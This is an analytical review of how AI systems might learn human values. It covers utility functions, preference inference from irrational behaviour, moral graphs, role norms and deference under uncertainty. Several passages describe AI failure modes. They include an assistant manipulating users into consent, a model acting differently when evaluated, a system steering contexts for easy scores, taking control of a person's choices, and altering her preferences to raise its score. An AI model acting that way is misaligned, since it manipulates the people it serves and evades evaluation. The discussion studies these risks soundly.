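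*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a complete utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, is impossible. Real decisions depend on a vast number of interacting variables, and no physically possible computer could evaluate all the combinations. Even a small number of variables produces too many combinations to ask a person about. Suppose thirty yes-or-no facts affect what is good for Marta, such as whether she has arthritis, lives alone or can drive. They can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion, and nobody could ask her about each one.

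The conclusion doesn't follow, because a function needs no separate entry for each case. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers without storing a table of answers. If each of the thirty facts changes Marta's score by a fixed amount, the builder needs only a starting score and one number for each fact, or 31 numbers in all. Facts may also interact in pairs, as when living alone matters more to someone who can't drive. There are 435 pairs, which brings the total to 466. Including triples would bring it to 4,526. In the later survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, each person included in the main estimates made about 640 choices. With that many choices from one person, a builder might estimate the effects of pairs, though with a lot of error, but would have to rely on other people's answers for the triples.

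Evidence could show whether circumstances combine this simply. The builder can fit the model to some combinations and test it on others. If it predicts both equally well, and adding terms for pairs and triples of circumstances doesn't improve its predictions, the simple form is probably about right. The test cases should combine circumstances at random, because when two usually occur together, such as age and illness, their separate effects are hard to tell apart. The test cases should also include rare combinations, because failures there hardly change the model's average accuracy. If it fails only for people who are deaf, recently widowed and new to the country, the average will look fine, but advice based on it could be terrible for them.

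This reply assumes that the builder has the right thirty facts. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that the values a model learns can include the effects of factors it leaves out. If Marta walks to the shops because the bus has no ramp, a model without data on ramps will treat her walking as a preference and keep recommending it after the bus gets a ramp. Repeated errors can reveal missing facts one at a time. The list of facts may never be complete, but it can still be good enough for most decisions.

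### Concepts that change in use

The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the problem of how a reasoning program can work out what an action changes and what stays the same. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, extends it to values. Any fixed statement of values uses the concepts of its time, but a powerful AI system changes the world it works in, and this can change what those concepts mean. Spizzirri concludes that the statement will not fit situations that the system creates.

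One of Spizzirri's examples is consent. Developers train an assistant to get its users' consent before doing anything important, which at the time means getting them to say yes. As the assistant becomes part of people's lives, it builds a rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist. They start saying yes to things they would never have approved without that relationship. The assistant still has their consent in the old sense, but perhaps not in the sense of free and unmanipulated agreement. The original training doesn't distinguish the two senses because nobody had needed to. Transparency could become ambiguous in the same way once a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

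Spizzirri thinks that retraining on new preferences would not solve this, because people would still express them in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since Spizzirri explains the new kind of consent clearly in ordinary English. A builder could likewise describe an assistant that befriends someone to get her agreement, and ask people whether the agreement should count, which they can judge before anyone has coined a word for it.

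The argument also applies only to values that stay fixed. Spizzirri argues that the trap begins when a specification stops updating from the process it governs, which is a reason to keep revising a model rather than to avoid building one. But revision may come too late. Someone has to notice that a concept has split before anyone can ask about it, and users who trust the assistant may be the last to notice. If Marta has already sold her flat on the assistant's advice, improving the definition of consent won't get it back.

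Spizzirri combines this problem with two others: facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, and some values have no common measure. The known remedies undermine each other. For example, a system can keep liberty and safety as separate goals instead of adding them up, but running the system may change what each goal means. Spizzirri accepts that this doesn't prove a remedy is impossible.

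### Values that nobody can write down

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that most human values are implicit. People rely on them without noticing, so they can't state them fully or precisely enough for a programmer to code them, and any written list will leave most of them out. The paper's example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved.

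This argument is convincing about written rules, but a learned model doesn't need them. Most people can't state the rules of their own grammar either, yet language models learn to write grammatically from examples. The paper itself says that language models absorb human values from their training text, so its argument against programming values explicitly leaves room for a machine to learn them.

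A model that learns values is harder to check. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a system correctly incorporates the intended values, from *validation*, which checks whether its decisions match what people value. Without a written statement of the values, there is little to verify the system against. Inspecting the learned rewards may not help because, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out, rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values. Their own method requires someone to name the values first, which people can't do for implicit values.

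The remaining question is how to validate the model. People can often recognise a bad verdict without being able to say which rule it breaks. Midas, for example, would have seen his mistake if someone had shown him the golden dinner beforehand. But even if people review 300 random verdicts and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be 1%, because a model with that error rate would pass such a review about 5% of the time. It would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions. The swapped answers in Wu's experiment suggest that reviewers can also approve verdicts they would otherwise have rejected.

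*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a limited number of tests may not identify a system's real objective if the system can behave differently when it is being evaluated. A simple scoring formula can't change its behaviour in this way, but a language model that produces the scores might.

### Separating values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward function, which represents what they want, and a *planner*, which includes all their biases and lapses and turns their wants into actions, which are all an observer sees.

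Suppose Marta never buys cake when she shops in the morning, but always eats it at night if there is some in the house. There are at least five explanations.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak will** | No cake at either time | Does what she wants in the morning and the opposite at night |
| **Inhibition** | Cake at both times | Does the opposite of what she wants in the morning and what she wants at night |
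| **Perfect success** | No cake in the morning, cake at night | Always does what she wants |
| **Perfect failure** | Cake in the morning, no cake at night | Always does the opposite of what she wants |
| **Pure habit** | Nothing | Follows the same habits whatever she wants |

All five predict exactly what she does, so watching her for another ten years wouldn't show which is right. The same problem arises in general, because for any behaviour we can define a planner that produces it whatever the person wants. That planner is compatible with every set of wants, so behaviour alone can't rule any of them out. Whatever a system then does to help, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some set of wants.

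Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle that philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of Marta has to contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Perfect success, perfect failure and pure habit need hardly anything more. For perfect success, the program describes what she does and adds that she wants to do exactly that. Therefore

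length of each of these three ≤ length of any explanation that fits + a small constant

We also can't use simplicity to decide between weak will and inhibition. Reversing both what Marta wants and how she chooses turns one explanation into the other and makes the program only slightly longer. A plausible account of a person is always about as simple as one that gives them the opposite values.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the correct explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation must be longer than the three absurdly simple ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, it has to record how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone offers for wine. The claim is very plausible for a whole person, and the result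 about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

Asking Marta doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Her statement that she wishes she ate less cake is another piece of behaviour, useful only if the builder assumes that she usually tells the truth about what she wants. Looking inside her head would also help only up to a point. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Someone who could read her reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if they knew what each part of it stood for.

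### What added assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a builder needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People rely on such assumptions constantly. Many would attribute Marta's cake to weak will, and hardly anyone would suggest perfect failure. The proof therefore rules out learning someone's values from their behaviour alone, but people don't learn about each other that way either.

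With enough assumptions, a researcher can calculate a single set of rewards from a person's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews how economists and AI researchers do this. Suppose a person faces 10 situations with 3 options in each. She has 30 rewards, but the frequencies of her choices supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three in each situation must add up to 100%. If the researcher fixes the reward of one option in every situation, the data can determine the other 20, provided the researcher also knows what the person expects to follow from each option and how much she discounts the future. If she doesn't choose in the way the researcher assumes, the calculation still gives a definite answer, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this need not be her real reward.

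A builder can infer more about people's values by making stronger assumptions about how they choose. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If a builder assumes only that this person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as always picking the best option, the builder can learn which option is best. No method is guaranteed to find how much better it is, because if the person ends up watching only thrillers, their choices don't show whether comedies are a close second. If the builder instead assumes that the person keeps choosing every kind of film, with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to the power of each kind's score, then four thrillers for every comedy would mean that thrillers score ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher.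 But someone who simply enjoys variety could also watch four thrillers for every comedy.

Bias in how people remember outcomes causes a similar problem. Suppose Marta remembers half of all bad meals as good. If 40% of a café's meals are good, she will remember 70% as good (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone with a fixed bias like this makes exactly the same pattern of choices as an unbiased person in a town with better cafés, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two people apart.

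Interfering can help if Marta's bias grows the more she likes a café, making her ignore more bad meals. After a long run of deliberately bad meals, she would stay when an unbiased customer would leave. The same test can fail if her bias is fixed. A kinder method is to find out how good the meals really are, but the proof doesn't allow the observer to do that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would make perfect failure very unlikely, because working out the best option and then rejecting it saves no effort. It would also give more weight to choices made after longer thought, which favours the choices Marta makes in the morning if she decides more carefully then. This is a reasonable way to treat many mistakes, but Marta may have thought for years about eating cake at night and concluded that it is one of the pleasures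 of her life. Some people would still call it weakness and others would not. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. More observation of Marta can't show which assumption is right, because explanations based on either fit her behaviour equally well.

### Models limited to one domain

A builder who finds these difficulties too great can attempt something smaller than one comprehensive model. The table compares four alternatives.

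| | What the builder records | When circumstances change | As the person ages | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain models** | Weights for one kind of decision | Add the new fact and re-estimate | Repeat a short survey | Tests of prediction within single domains |
| **Moral graphs** | Values for each context, and which are wiser | Use the values for the new context | Add contexts and judgements | One study of 500 Americans |
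| **Role norms** | Standards for a job, such as assistant | Apply the same standards to the new facts | Keep most standards while the person's wishes change | Ratings of single tasks and conversations |
| **Deferring models** | A range of plausible scores | Widen the range and ask | Ask again, while the person can answer | Mostly theoretical |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score suits narrow decisions such as buying groceries or planning a journey, because people are usually willing to trade off the relevant values. Spizzirri also accepts fixed values for limited tools that people monitor. Contextualists about well-being would expect different domains to need different standards anyway.

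In a travel model, for example, if an extra minute lowers a route's score by 0.1 and an extra pound lowers it by 0.5, the traveller values an hour at £12. Transport planners can use this figure, but it can mislead if the model omits something important. A woman who takes the slow, cheap bus because she can't drive would seem to put a low value on her time. If Marta develops arthritis, the model's builder can add walking distance and estimate the weights again. The survey is also short enough to repeat every year as she gets older.

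Domain models have the clearest tests, because a builder can compare a prediction with the person's next choice. The medical predictors are about as accurate as relatives, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered the values of simulated travellers. But according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, formal methods rarely produce better decisions than an experienced person makes, even in restricted settings.

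The main weakness of using several models is that more than one can cover the same decision, such as whether Marta at 80 should move nearer her daughter. The social worker's and the friend's models of Masha have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider letting a system change its weights with the context, but warn that this could give the system an incentive to manipulate the context, for example by steering people into situations where high scores are easy to get.

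### Values attached to contexts

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) attaches values to contexts instead of adding them up. A chatbot asks people how an AI system should answer a difficult question and what they would pay attention to in answering it themselves. If someone begins with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made. It then summarises what matters to each person on a *values card*. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and one answer was to help her find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective.

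Participants then read stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, and say whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" means the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. When most participants agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, and the arrows form a *moral graph*. They find the best value for a context using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D gets some credit from both judgements.

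The researchers tried this with 500 Americans representative in age, sex and politics. Three divisive questions produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle of contradictory judgements. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. They were about as likely to approve of values from a different question (38.3%) as of values from their own (38.2%). This suggests that the values can transfer between contexts, but software had selected cards close to each participant's own value, which probably made the two figures more alike.

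The study is good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the graph's arrows point to wiser values, because a language model wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, and the study didn't test whether people still agreed with their answers years later.

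The graph handles changed circumstances well because it can hold different values for different contexts, such as grief and holiday planning. It handles ageing less well. A builder can make age part of the context, but the arrows are meant to record gains in wisdom, and Marta at 80 may care less about work without being wiser than she was at 35. People could vote on whether the Russian became wiser when he lost his socialist ideals, but his wife would have no obvious reason to accept the majority's verdict. Klingefjord and colleagues add that the graph may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise, and advanced AI may create many of these.

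### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving AI systems standards suited to their roles, and argue that developers already do something similar. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, they are judging how well it does a job, not describing what they want from life. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that someone's preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best.

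If Marta asked such an assistant about moving closer to her daughter, it would explain the likely effects on her health, friendships and savings, and leave the decision to her. It could treat her much the same way at 35 and at 80, because the standards for its conduct can stay the same while her values change. Some standards would still have to vary with age. A good assistant for an eight-year-old would sometimes refuse requests that an adult could insist on.

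An assistant that follows role norms still needs a model of the person it helps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it has to learn each user's preferences, and it can't decide which effects of a move to mention to Marta without some idea of what is good for her. But its model can be much less complete, because Marta supplies the rest. Their paper is conceptual and reports no test of its own. Training on people's ratings has taught systems to meet standards within a task or conversation, which is much easier than helping someone well for forty years.

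### Models that report doubt and defer

A model can also report how certain it is and leave doubtful decisions to the person. Suppose it is 80% sure that Marta would prefer an earlier train, a mistake would lose her 2 points, and asking her would lose her 1 point in time and annoyance. The expected loss from booking without asking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, which is less than the loss from asking, so it should book the train. If it is 80% sure that she would want to sell her flat, and a mistake would lose her 50 points, the expected loss is 10 points, so it should ask. Spizzirri objects that deferring to people on every decision doesn't scale. This rule defers only when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from asking, though the builder still needs a standard of well-being to measure how bad a mistake would be.

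Deferring is well suited to change. The builder can widen the range of plausible scores after a bereavement, or simply as time passes since the last survey, so that the model defers more often. But the model's confidence has to be accurate, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. A builder can check this for train journeys but not for selling a flat, which Marta may do only once. A model can also have high confidence in a wrong conclusion, like the one that treated her refusals of the hay fever tablet as growing evidence of how much she feared a reaction.

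Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a system will defer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If it is 90% sure that Marta eats cake at night out of weak will, it may get the highest score by locking the cupboard, whatever she says.

Uncertainty can even encourage a system to change her, as in the earlier cases of changing reward functions. Suppose leaving Marta alone scores 10. The system could instead make her want something that is very easy to provide. Her life would then score 8 by her original wants and 100 by the new ones. If the system gives the new wants only a 5% chance of being the ones that count, the change has an expected score of

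0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 100 = 12.6

This is more than 10, so a system that maximised the expected score would change her. To prevent this, the builder needs a separate rule against manipulation, such as one of the standards for a good assistant.

Deferring also requires someone who can answer. A patient in a coma can't, and if Marta at 28 asks whether to have a child, returning the question to her doesn't help her decide.
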